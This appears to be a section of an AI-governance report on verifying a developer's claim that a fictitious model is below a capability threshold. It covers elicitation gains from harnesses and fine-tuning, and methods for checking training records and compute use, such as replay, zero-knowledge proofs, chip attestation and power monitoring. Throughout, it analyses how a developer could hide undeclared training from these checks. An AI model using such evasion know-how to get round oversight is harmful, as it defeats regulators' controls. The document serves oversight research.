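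With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarised long histories so it could build on earlier work. The two headline scores came from different reasoning-effort settings. With both at maximum effort, the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 98.6 percent with the other. With effort set to "none", it scored 35.2 and 96.7 percent. In the headline runs, the better result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a spending limit would not have prevented the gain.

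OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores suggest, but ARC Prize's later results are consistent with this finding. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's Zero Energy network could serve as a comparison for Claim A, so a regulator should check how the agent software in that test handled the model's memory.

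The effect will differ on other tasks. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most real situations, and memory matters a great deal when a model has to learn the rules as it plays. Evaluators for Claim A would have to measure the gain on simulated attacks, using several of the best public harnesses.

### Cooperation among agents

Several copies of a model can divide up a task. On an internal Anthropic test of research tasks, a team of agents running Claude Sonnet 4, led by an agent running the larger Claude Opus 4, did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone. One of the tasks, finding all the board members of a long list of companies, is easy to split up. Part of the gain probably came from using more tokens, since token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance on a separate test of finding obscure information online.

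Cooperation can also make results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that, compared with a single agent, teams did up to 80.8 percent better on financial analysis, which agents could divide up, and up to 70 percent worse on planning in which each step depended on the last. A network attack involves both kinds of work, since agents can scan many machines at once but often have to break into one before they can reach the next. Evaluators should try several arrangements and use the best result, because an attacker who finds that a team does worse can go back to one agent.

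### Further training and the one-third rule

Others can fine-tune a model to add abilities that its developer left out. In 2026, fine-tuning that cost less than $80 restored nearly all the performance that the filtered protein model had lost. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent.

The European Commission treats whoever modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the modified version, with duties of their own, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the fictitious model, a third is 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train it on another 2 trillion tokens. The 1 percent that Claims A and B allow is far below that.

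Techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed show how much a cheaper change can do.

| Further training | Share of original compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser (WebGPT) | About 0.01% | More than 13 on a question-answering test |
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | About 0.1% | More than 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates |
| Following instructions (InstructGPT) | About 0.3% | More than 3,900 at following instructions, but none on many other tests |
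| Imitating a larger model's explanations | About 2.5% | About 10 on a range of tests |
| Studying carefully cleaned scientific text | About 10% | More than 67 on maths tests |

None of these changes would meet the one-third criterion. Compute is only an indicative criterion, so the Commission's principle could still cover a change that uses little compute but has a significant effect. A company that checked only its compute would not notice that the principle applied. Changes to tools, running time or agent software use no training compute. Caputo points out that the AI Act regulates "models", although the systems and agents built from them may become more important sources of risk.

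If the modifier does not know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10^23 FLOP. That is only about 3 percent of the fictitious model's original compute, so a company with less information would, oddly, become a provider after using much less compute.

The Commission reasonably set a high limit to avoid imposing duties on every small company that adapts a model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit. But a regulator who relied on this rule to decide when to reassess Claim A would miss most of the changes that could make the claim false.

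### Writing the allowance into a certificate

A certificate, the regulator's written acceptance of a below-threshold claim, can state a gain factor. The developer multiplies the model's training compute by this factor and shows that models trained with that much compute still fail at the dangerous task. Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at capability levels below those known to be dangerous. A gain factor can allow for methods nobody has found yet, but choosing it takes judgement because the gains in the table range from about 10 to thousands depending on the task.

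The certificate can instead cover only the model as the developer serves it, with listed tools, a maximum number of tokens and attempts, and no fine-tuning by customers. Evaluators can test those conditions directly, but the certificate would not apply to a stolen copy. Limiting the certificate this way fits a change that Goemans and colleagues describe, from asking what a model can do to asking what someone with given resources could get it to do in a given time.

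A third possibility is to require a new assessment whenever someone modifies the model. The trigger should depend on the kind of change as well as the compute it used. For Claim A, it could be a higher token limit, a new tool, or any fine-tuning on security material. The developer could first repeat the inexpensive component tests and do a full assessment only if the scores rose. A new public harness can also improve the model without anyone modifying it, so someone has to watch for such advances. Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring agent benchmarks, code repositories and new research. New software that greatly improves similar models should also trigger a new assessment.

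### Hosted models and published weights

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can enforce some of these conditions. It can limit tokens per account, refuse to offer fine-tuning, watch for suspicious use and withdraw the model if a new method makes it dangerous. But a customer can still divide the work among several accounts, or connect the model to tools through a short program. A certificate for a hosted model should therefore assume that customers have tools even if the developer offers none, and the token limit should apply to each verified customer across all their accounts.

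Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies or enforce any condition of use, including a licence term that forbids attacks. Developers who want the EU's open-source exemptions must let people modify the model freely. The European Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions on dangerous uses, but a licence that banned fine-tuning would not qualify for the exemptions.

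Goemans and colleagues consider whether cloud companies could detect customers misusing a model on rented hardware, either by verifying their identities or by looking for unusual patterns of computing. They acknowledge serious privacy, legal and commercial obstacles. It is also unclear whether dangerous use would look unusual. Users can also run a 30-billion-parameter model on a few chips of their own, which cloud companies can't monitor.

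For published weights, a certificate limited to listed tools is of little use, and nobody can ensure that people report their modifications. The regulator has to rely on a gain factor large enough to cover what people will do with the model. Claim A applies only within its limits of $5,000 and 1 percent further training, which attackers can exceed. It does not cover an attacker with $50,000, so the regulator has to decide whether such attackers are common enough to matter.

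### Whether the compute gap survives

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 9.3 times the fictitious model's training compute, so any gain factor above 9.3 puts the model over the threshold. The table applies factors of 5 and 20, which Davidson and colleagues highlight. The last column starts from the 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP calculated earlier, which already allows for a 30 percent error in the compute estimate and a year of progress in training methods.

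| Gain factor | Equivalent compute | With the earlier allowances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 5.4 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 20 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 |

A factor of 5 alone would not close the gap, but a factor of 20 would. With the earlier allowances included, any factor above about 2.4 would close it. Closing the gap would not change the model's legal status, because the Commission counts only actual training compute. But the developer could no longer say that the model, with everything people might add to it, was clearly weaker than models at the EU threshold.

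This multiplication can count the same gain twice. If evaluators gave the comparison models the same tools and running budget that Claim A allows, the results already include those gains, and the factor has to cover only 1 percent of further training and a year of better software. A factor of 2 would give 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which still leaves a gap. But nobody has measured the right factor for network attacks. A factor measured on older models may also be too low for a new one, since AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget.

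Claim B needs little allowance for these additions, because it excludes tools, outside documents and training on the listed knowledge. Running longer could still help the model infer some answers, so evaluators should give it the full $5,000 when they test it.

For Claim A, the developer would do better to measure as many of the gains as it can. Evaluators could fine-tune the model with 1 percent of its original compute, using harmless exercises in the skills the attack requires, and connect it to the best public software. They could then run the easier 2.5-hour attacks, which serve as an early warning for the 20-hour one, and allow each attempt the full 100 million tokens planned for the longer attack. If the model failed every attempt, the gain factor would only have to cover better software, better fine-tuning data and lower prices over the next 12 months.

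## Checking that the training records are true

The compute estimate, the data list and the architecture file behind Claims A and B all come from the developer. If the developer trained the model on other data, or for longer than it admits, these records describe a different model from the one under assessment. The regulator therefore needs evidence that the records describe the run that produced the weights being assessed. An inspector can repeat parts of the training, check a mathematical proof of it, or rely on statements signed by the chips. Repeating parts is the most practical option today, but it can easily miss a short period of undeclared training.

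### What the developer has to record

To repeat a piece of training, an inspector needs everything that determined its result.

| Record | Contents | What the inspector does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data list | Every training document, in the order the model saw it | Repeats the training and searches for excluded material |
| Code | The training program and the software versions it relies on | Repeats the training and checks the architecture |
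| Hyperparameters | Settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights | Repeats the training with the same settings |
| Random seeds | The numbers from which the program generates its random choices | Reproduces the initial weights and the data order |
| Saved states | Copies of the weights at regular intervals | Uses them as the start and end points of each check |
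| Hardware logs | Which chips ran, when, and how much they computed | Compares the declared compute with what the chips could do |

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calls the data, settings and saved states together a training transcript. The weights alone are often not enough to resume training, because many training programs also use running averages of recent changes. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training by repeating it, therefore includes these averages in each saved state.

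### Commitment and replay, step by step

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer who sends the regulator a file's hash commits to the file's contents without revealing them. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) arranges the hashes in a tree, so the developer can later reveal only the data and saved states for the part under inspection and show that they belong to the committed record.

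The check, called replay, then works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer sends the regulator hashes of the data list, code, hyperparameters and seeds.
2. During training, the developer saves the model's state at regular intervals and sends the hash of each state immediately. The training between two saved states is a segment.
3. After training, the inspector picks segments at random, in a way the developer cannot predict.
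4. For each segment, the developer hands over the two saved states and the data used between them. The inspector checks that they match the hashes.
5. The inspector starts from the first state, repeats the training and compares the result with the second.
6. The inspector hashes the weights that the developer plans to release and checks that they match the last committed state.

If the developer sends the hashes only after training, it has time to prepare a false history. A developer that decides to make a below-threshold claim after the run cannot go back and commit to the records, so a regulator that may want this evidence has to ask for it before training starts.

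The repeated segment rarely matches exactly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and chips working in parallel don't always add in the same order. The inspector therefore has to allow some difference. Let W₀ be the saved state at the start of the segment, W₁ the reported state at the end, and Ŵ the state the inspector obtains. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the measure

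error = 2 × ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / (‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖),

where the double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. This is the gap between the two end states as a share of the average distance the weights moved during the segment. The inspector can set the permitted error by repeating an honest segment several times and seeing how much the results differ.

### How much random replay can find

If a share f of the segments is false, n random replays find at least one with probability

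1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose the developer of the fictitious model saved 10,000 states, so each segment covers 600 million tokens, and the inspector replays 300 segments. The last column gives earlier examples of what a similar share of extra training can do.

| False segments | Share of the run | Chance of finding at least one | What a similar share of training has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95% | The most further training that Claims A and B allow |
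| 40 | 0.4% | 70% | Restored nearly all the performance that a protein model had lost through data filtering |
| 10 | 0.1% | 26% | Taught Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools |
| 1 | 0.01% | 3% | Taught WebGPT to use a web browser |

Replaying randomly chosen segments of a training run is likely to expose a record that is false in many places, but a developer could change a capability in one or a few segments and probably avoid being caught. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single false segment, the inspector would have to replay 95 percent of the run.

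The inspector can improve the odds of catching a false record by choosing some segments deliberately. A developer who adds a capability late in training has less reason to fear that the model will forget it, so the inspector should always replay the last segments of pre-training and all the fine-tuning. Segments in which the weights changed unusually much are also worth replaying.

Replaying 300 of the 10,000 segments takes 3 percent of the original compute, or about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, 100 H100 chips would need about eight days. If each saved state takes 12 bytes per parameter, the 10,000 states fill 3.6 petabytes. Saving only 1,000 states would reduce this to 360 terabytes, but the inspector would have to replay about 260 of the 1,000 longer segments, or 26 percent of the run, to have the same chance of finding a false segment if 1 percent were false. To save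 fewer states without replaying so much, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat a chosen segment on its own machines and save more states along the way. The inspector would then choose among the shorter pieces.

### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 to settle who had trained a model. The owner supports its claim with model states saved during training, and a checker repeats the training between some of them. Researchers later showed that forged records could pass the check in early versions of the scheme.

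A regulator also needs a stronger guarantee than proof-of-learning provides. Proof-of-learning is meant to identify who did the training, so it only has to stop someone from faking a record with less compute than the real training took. A developer hiding dangerous data has already done the training and may be willing to use much more compute to fake a record. Choi and colleagues therefore define proof-of-training-data, a procedure meant to convince a checker that a particular dataset produced particular weights, however much compute the developer has. They propose tests towards this goal but do not claim that the tests are provably secure.

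One of their tests relies on a model being temporarily better at predicting text it was just trained on. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved its state 18 times. On average, the model predicted a segment's text better than similar text it had never seen, and this advantage was greatest immediately after that segment and then faded. The pattern is missing if a developer invents a saved state or skips much of the declared data. The inspector needs to test only about 1 percent of the text in each segment, and these tests use about 1.3 percent of the original training compute, not counting any replay. The effect also appeared in Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and was clearer in the larger ones.

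Choi and colleagues also require the developer to derive the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the documents, so changing even one document would change both completely. This makes it very hard for a developer to finish training and then construct a different dataset that appears to produce the same weights.

These tests are much better at showing that the developer used the declared data than at showing that it used nothing else. The memory test cannot check for undeclared text because the inspector does not know what text to test. When Choi and colleagues added 5 percent of computer code, or 50 percent more ordinary web text, to a single segment, the memory test did not detect either addition. The weights moved unusually far in that segment, and replay confirmed the discrepancy, but they acknowledge that a modest addition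 in a few segments would go undetected. The memory effect also seems weaker near the end of training, when a developer would be likely to add a capability.

The scheme also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its data during training and nobody can hash the whole dataset in advance. This is a serious gap for Claim A, because reinforcement learning can improve attack skills. The developer can still save every attempt and its score, and an inspector can replay some of the updates, but the data-dependent seed no longer provides protection.

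### Why exact replay would help

An undeclared addition to the training data can go undetected if its effect is smaller than the permitted error. The biology filter in the earlier example missed 60,000 tokens. If a developer secretly added that many to one segment of the fictitious model's training, they would make up 0.01 percent of the segment, and their effect might be smaller than the ordinary differences between chips. If replay reproduced every bit, a single extra document would normally change the hash, and the inspector would not need to permit any error.

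In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues developed a method for repeating training consistently despite hardware differences. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *zkLLMPoT* that the method still depends on an outside auditor who can repeat the training. In a related approach, several parties run the same computation and a referee settles any disagreement. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that only one of the parties has to be honest. But even exact replay would not make an auditor more likely to pick a false segment to check. If only one of 10,000 segments were false, replaying 300 at random would still miss it 97 percent of the time.

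### Snapshots taken by the chips

In replay, the developer decides what to save. Shavit proposes that the chips also keep their own record. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) would briefly pause the work, copy whatever part of the model's weights is in the chip's memory, and hash the copy. The hash would go into storage that only the firmware can write to, or to a server that the inspector trusts. Later, the developer would have to produce a training transcript that leads to those weights. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew when the next copy was due could load other weights just beforehand.

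Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit doesn't think remote reports from the chips are enough, since someone with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's protections. He expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could find.

At the rate in his examples, one snapshot per chip every ten days, training the fictitious model on 1,000 chips for 25 days would produce about 2,500 snapshots. Further training with 1 percent of that compute would produce about 25. Further training with 0.01 percent would take only about 2.5 chip-days and would have about a 22 percent chance of producing any snapshots. Snapshots can therefore confirm the main run but, like random replay, can miss a short one.

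### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation followed stated rules without revealing the private numbers in it. A regulator could use one to check a training run without seeing the data or the weights, which a developer may regard as trade secrets.

The developer first commits to the data and weights, then translates each training step into equations in whole-number arithmetic. The proof shows that the developer knows intermediate values that satisfy all the equations. Much of the work is checking large sums, because matrix multiplication adds up many products. In a method called sumcheck, the checker sends a random challenge in each round, and each answer halves the number of terms left. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a false total has a negligible chance of passing. Producing a proof is far slower than training, because the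 proof has to account for every intermediate value and AI chips are not designed for this kind of arithmetic.

Early proofs of training covered only very simple models. Garg and colleagues (2023) demonstrated them for logistic regression, a basic statistical method, and Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) extended them to a neural network that recognises images. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that each new proof in Kaizen also confirms the one before it, so the final proof does not grow with the number of training steps.

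More recent systems prove fine-tuning steps that leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also proves that the developer used only approved data and did not skip or reorder updates. The figures below, from Xia and colleagues and from Liang and colleagues, are not directly comparable because the hardware and settings differ.

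| System | What it proves | Largest language model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | A full training step | None (an image network called VGG-11) | About 15 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step on added parameters | 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds per step, for models from 3 billion parameters |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | A fine-tuning step on added parameters, with approved data | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
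| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's loss on 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long to prove a fine-tuning step as to carry it out. If full pre-training had the same overhead, proving the fictitious model's run on the 1,000 chips that trained it would take about 69 years, and proving a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 640 years. Both estimates are probably too low, because full training changes all the weights and every change needs a proof. Memory is another obstacle. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total. The work fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip only because the program handles one layer at a time.

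Proving that training was done as recorded is more feasible for short fine-tuning runs, where random replay is weakest. At VeriLoRA's speeds, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks on one chip for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. A proof that started from the committed state at the end of pre-training and ended at the released weights would rule out undeclared training in between. The inspector would still have to examine the fine-tuning data or trust whoever approved it.

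Liang and colleagues have the developer prove the finished model's loss on chosen text instead of proving how the model was trained, so proving time does not depend on the length of training. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text. For Claim B, an auditor could choose text about the listed biology and see how badly the model predicts it, without access to the weights. But the result covers only the chosen text and involves no elicitation, and a developer could have trained the model to do badly on such text. The reported proving times are also sums of times from tests of the main components, not measurements of a complete proof.

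### Attestation by secure hardware

Many processors contain secret keys that their owners cannot easily read. With attestation, the hardware uses such a key to sign a statement about what program it ran. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how companies such as EQTY Lab want to apply this to training. The processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software they load at the start, and create a temporary key to sign any code or data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check that they match the signatures. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, this adds little computation, but the auditor has to trust the hardware's protections and its maker.

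When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia offered an early version of this technology, but it worked only within a single server, and large training runs use many. Nvidia did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering, and researchers sometimes find flaws in such systems that attackers can exploit without touching the hardware. Petrie and Aarne think the technology may be secure enough for regulation within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break the protections.

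An attested record covers only training that ran on attesting hardware, so detecting unrecorded runs requires separate checks. It also does not show what the data contain. If a developer loads a file of attack exercises labelled "programming practice", the hardware will correctly sign the file's hash, so someone has to read the file to find that the label is false.

### The FlexHEG proposal

Petrie, Aarne and two colleagues propose purpose-built hardware, called FlexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). It would place each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, that would observe the data and instructions going to and from the chip. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

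The guarantee processors would issue signed receipts for each piece of work and combine them. If three chips contributed X, Y and Z operations to a result, a combined receipt could show only that X + Y + Z is below 10^25. To check that a chip did the declared work, a guarantee processor could recompute a small random part of it, much as an inspector replays segments. The receipts could also contain hashes of the training data.

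Petrie and colleagues believe the same records could confirm a model's architecture and whether its developer used particular training techniques. For the fictitious model, a receipt could confirm that the program ran 60 layers once per token, and might show whether the developer used reinforcement learning. Petrie and colleagues concede that knowing only whether a developer used reinforcement learning may not be very useful. For Claim A, the regulator would also need to know which tasks the model practised.

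Counting operations has a loophole similar to the one that distillation creates in compute thresholds. Data from outside the system may contain the results of earlier training, including a model's weights, without any receipt for the compute used to produce them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could approve large amounts of outside data, or that the system could delay its use. If each run were limited to 10^26 FLOP and outside data were delayed by three months, a developer restarting from its own results would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP.

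Petrie and colleagues acknowledge several other difficulties. Strong physical security and reliable checking methods could take years to develop, and early versions may have to compromise on both. Devices probably cannot check every rule automatically, so developers would have to share some information with an authority. States can probably break the best current enclosures, although the cost per device is unknown. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built the mechanism into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in the most advanced training. Adding components to existing servers would be faster but less secure.

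Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states cannot yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort. They also point out that the openness needed to prove compliance can make a state less secure, which is why privacy matters so much in these designs.

### Choosing among the methods

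| Method | What it can prove | Cost | Secrecy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replay | The sampled segments follow from the declared data and code, within a tolerance | 3% of training compute in the example, plus storage | Low: the inspector handles data, code and weights | Usable now if the inspector has suitable chips |
| Proof-of-training-data tests | The developer trained on most of the declared data | About 1.3% of training compute, plus any replay | Low | Tested on models of up to 1 billion parameters |
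| Chip snapshots | The declared run explains the weights found in the chips' memory | Brief pauses, storage and visits by inspectors | Medium: hashes hide the weights until a check | A proposal with unsolved problems |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Every declared step followed the stated rules | About 1,000 times the original work for fine-tuning | High | Single fine-tuning steps at up to 13 billion parameters |
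| Attestation | Which code and data the hardware loaded | Little extra computation | Low if an auditor reads the logs | Limited to single servers in April 2025 |
| FlexHEG | Compute, data, architecture and perhaps training techniques | New hardware and years of development | High, if devices can check the rules themselves | A proposal, with some parts in prototype |

For the fictitious model, a regulator could require an inspector to replay 300 random segments of pre-training, the last 100 segments of pre-training, and all the fine-tuning. The extra 100 segments would use another 1 percent of the training compute. To protect trade secrets, the inspector could run the replays on an isolated cluster at the developer's premises and take away only the results.

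This would support the compute estimate behind Claim A fairly well, since a developer could not easily hide a large amount of extra training inside the declared run. It would give less assurance for Claim B, because a few documents containing the listed knowledge could be in one of the thousands of segments that nobody replayed, or could have too small an effect for replay to detect. The regulator should therefore still test the finished model on the closed list of questions, even if every replayed segment matches.

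## Checking that nothing is missing from the records

Replaying segments of a declared training run can confirm that it happened as described, but not that the developer recorded every run that mattered. To look for omissions, a regulator can compare the declared work with the capacity of all the developer's chips, collect evidence from sources other than the developer, and confirm that the certified model is the one customers use.

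### What true records can leave out

A developer might fine-tune the model again after the inspection, and nobody would notice without comparing the hash of the new weights with the certified hash. The developer might also train a second model without disclosing it and deploy it under the certified model's name. Customers would then be using the second model, although the certificate would still be correct about the first.

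An undeclared teacher model is harder to find. The developer could secretly train a model to carry out network attacks, then train the declared model on its worked solutions and record them as programming exercises. The declared run would pass every check because its records don't cover the teacher's training.

The teacher model may also belong to another company, in which case none of its training ran on the developer's own chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow the leaders so closely. The estimate includes the benefit of published ideas, proven shortcuts and stolen secrets as well as distillation, so it does not show how much a teacher model alone helps. It still suggests that a regulator should check the developer's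 list of teacher models against its payments to other AI companies.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Undeclared training needs chips, and chips are easier to count than files. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure compute, for example by operations per second or memory, and that only a few companies have large amounts of it. The developer declares every AI chip it owns or rents and logs every job that runs on them. An auditor then compares the chip-hours available with the chip-hours the log explains. (A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour.)

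An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 1.78 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so the fictitious model's training took

1.08 × 10^24 / 1.78 × 10^18 ≈ 607,000 chip-hours.

A cluster of 1,000 H100s supplies 8.76 million chip-hours a year. If the auditor cannot account for 5 percent of them, those 438,000 chip-hours are enough for a run of 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The table compares this gap with runs of different sizes.

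| Run | Chip-hours | Share of the cluster's year |
|---|---|---|
| The fictitious model's whole training | 607,000 | 6.9% |
| The unexplained time | 438,000 | 5% |
| Further training with 1% of the original compute | 6,070 | 0.07% |
| Further training with 0.01% of the original compute | 61 | 0.0007% |

The gap is too small for a second copy of the whole run, but it is large enough for 72 rounds of the further training that Claims A and B allow. To rule out even one round, the auditor would have to account for more than 99.93 percent of the cluster's time.

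The totals can also agree when the log is wrong. Suppose the developer reports that its chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed during the declared run, when they really ran at 50 percent. The log would show 758,000 chip-hours instead of 607,000, and the difference would be enough for 25 rounds of further training. Replay helps because an inspector who repeats a segment on the same kind of chip can time it.

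### The disclosure proposals of November 2026

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposes making this kind of accounting routine. AI companies would report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check that the compute they can see is divided as reported, and that the company is not using any compute they can't see. The aim is to let companies prove that they are slowing AI development. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for doing so needs both checks, except those that switch off the chips.

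*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that the company log every job with its GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI training.) For research jobs, the log would also give the owner, the code, the datasets, and links to any jobs or agents the work started. For customer requests, it would record which model answered and whether the exchange is later used for training. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs by whether they advance AI capabilities. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not advancing capabilities.

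A regulator judging a claim that a model is below the threshold would learn more from the log than from the published totals. An auditor could use the links between jobs to trace a dataset back to the model that generated it, and so find an undeclared teacher model. The auditor could also search for any job that loaded the certified model's weights.

The auditor should ask for evidence that chips recorded as idle really did nothing, because a developer could report a whole training run as idle time. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, 7 percent of the compute is idle, a category that covers spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use. On the 1,000-chip cluster, 7 percent of a year is 613,000 chip-hours, slightly more than the fictitious model's whole training used.

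Dean and Larsen think companies could evade their baseline method too easily for it to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. This figure is an estimate, not a trial result. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published relatively quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

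An error of 6 percent may be acceptable for their purpose, which is to move compute away from research that advances capabilities. They roughly estimate that capping such research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly accelerate AI research, by a year. If the error is a share of total compute, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent, which would weaken the slowdown but not cancel it. The same error is far too large for verifying that a model is below a capability threshold, because a company with a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000 of them, enough to train the fictitious model from scratch in about ten hours.

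### Evidence from outside the records

A site's electricity meter can show whether supposedly idle chips were working. If a busy chip uses about 1 kilowatt, including cooling, the fictitious model's training would use about 600 megawatt-hours, or 7 percent of what the 1,000-chip cluster would use in a year at full load. An auditor might notice that much. Further training with 1 percent as much compute would use about 6 megawatt-hours, which would be too little to distinguish from the ordinary effects of weather and workload on electricity use.

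Measuring each chip separately is much more sensitive. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by a GPU for 23.4 hours with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable. Kimpson trained a detection program only on permitted work, which was either idling or inference (running a finished model), so the program needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with permitted inference, the program caught all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

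At that speed, a monitor could catch even the 61-chip-hour run in the table. But the program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, a rate that would produce about 114 false alarms an hour across 1,000 chips. The monitor also depends on an honest reference recording, which an inspector would have to supervise. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Leaving idling out of the recording is easier to notice, because the alarm then sounds almost constantly whenever the chip is idle. Kimpson also treated all training as prohibited, but most developers legitimately train several models, so a monitor would have to tell one training run from another.

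Chip sales show who could train a large model. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppliers need a licence to provide chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size could train the fictitious model in 33 days and add 1 percent of further training in eight hours, so a rule like this does not restrict small training runs. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI compute. A list of the chips a developer owns can therefore omit much of the compute it uses, so the declaration should also cover rented chips.

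A developer could also divide a job among several cloud accounts so that each part looks too small to matter. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist use realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can do to derive a possible way to detect this. Detection is difficult for runs of 61 chip-hours because thousands of innocent customers rent as much.

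Network links can reveal training because groups of chips working on one model have to exchange a lot of data. Inspectors can copy the traffic with a tap and recompute a model's outputs on other machines to check that the traffic contains what the operator declared. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes recomputation strict enough to leave less than 0.01 percent of capacity for hidden data. Developers then could not smuggle out the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning, which they would need for training elsewhere. But a small run may not use these links. A single server with eight H100s could complete the 1 percent of further training in about a month, and all the traffic could stay inside that server.

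Physical inspections can find undeclared chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China that would register and inspect chip factories, buyers and data centres. MIRI's draft agreement also relies on tracking chips. With such a register, an inspector could compare the serial numbers of the chips in a building with the manufacturer's delivery records. But a chip that is registered and in the right building can still do undeclared work.

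Employees may know about work that no instrument records. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that interviews and whistleblower protections could be enough to verify how a company uses its compute if the government imposed harsh penalties for cheating, though it still favors auditors with access like that of privileged employees. Interviews work better for large projects because more people know about them. If each person who knew about a hidden run had an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 99.5 percent with 50 people but only 41 percent with five.

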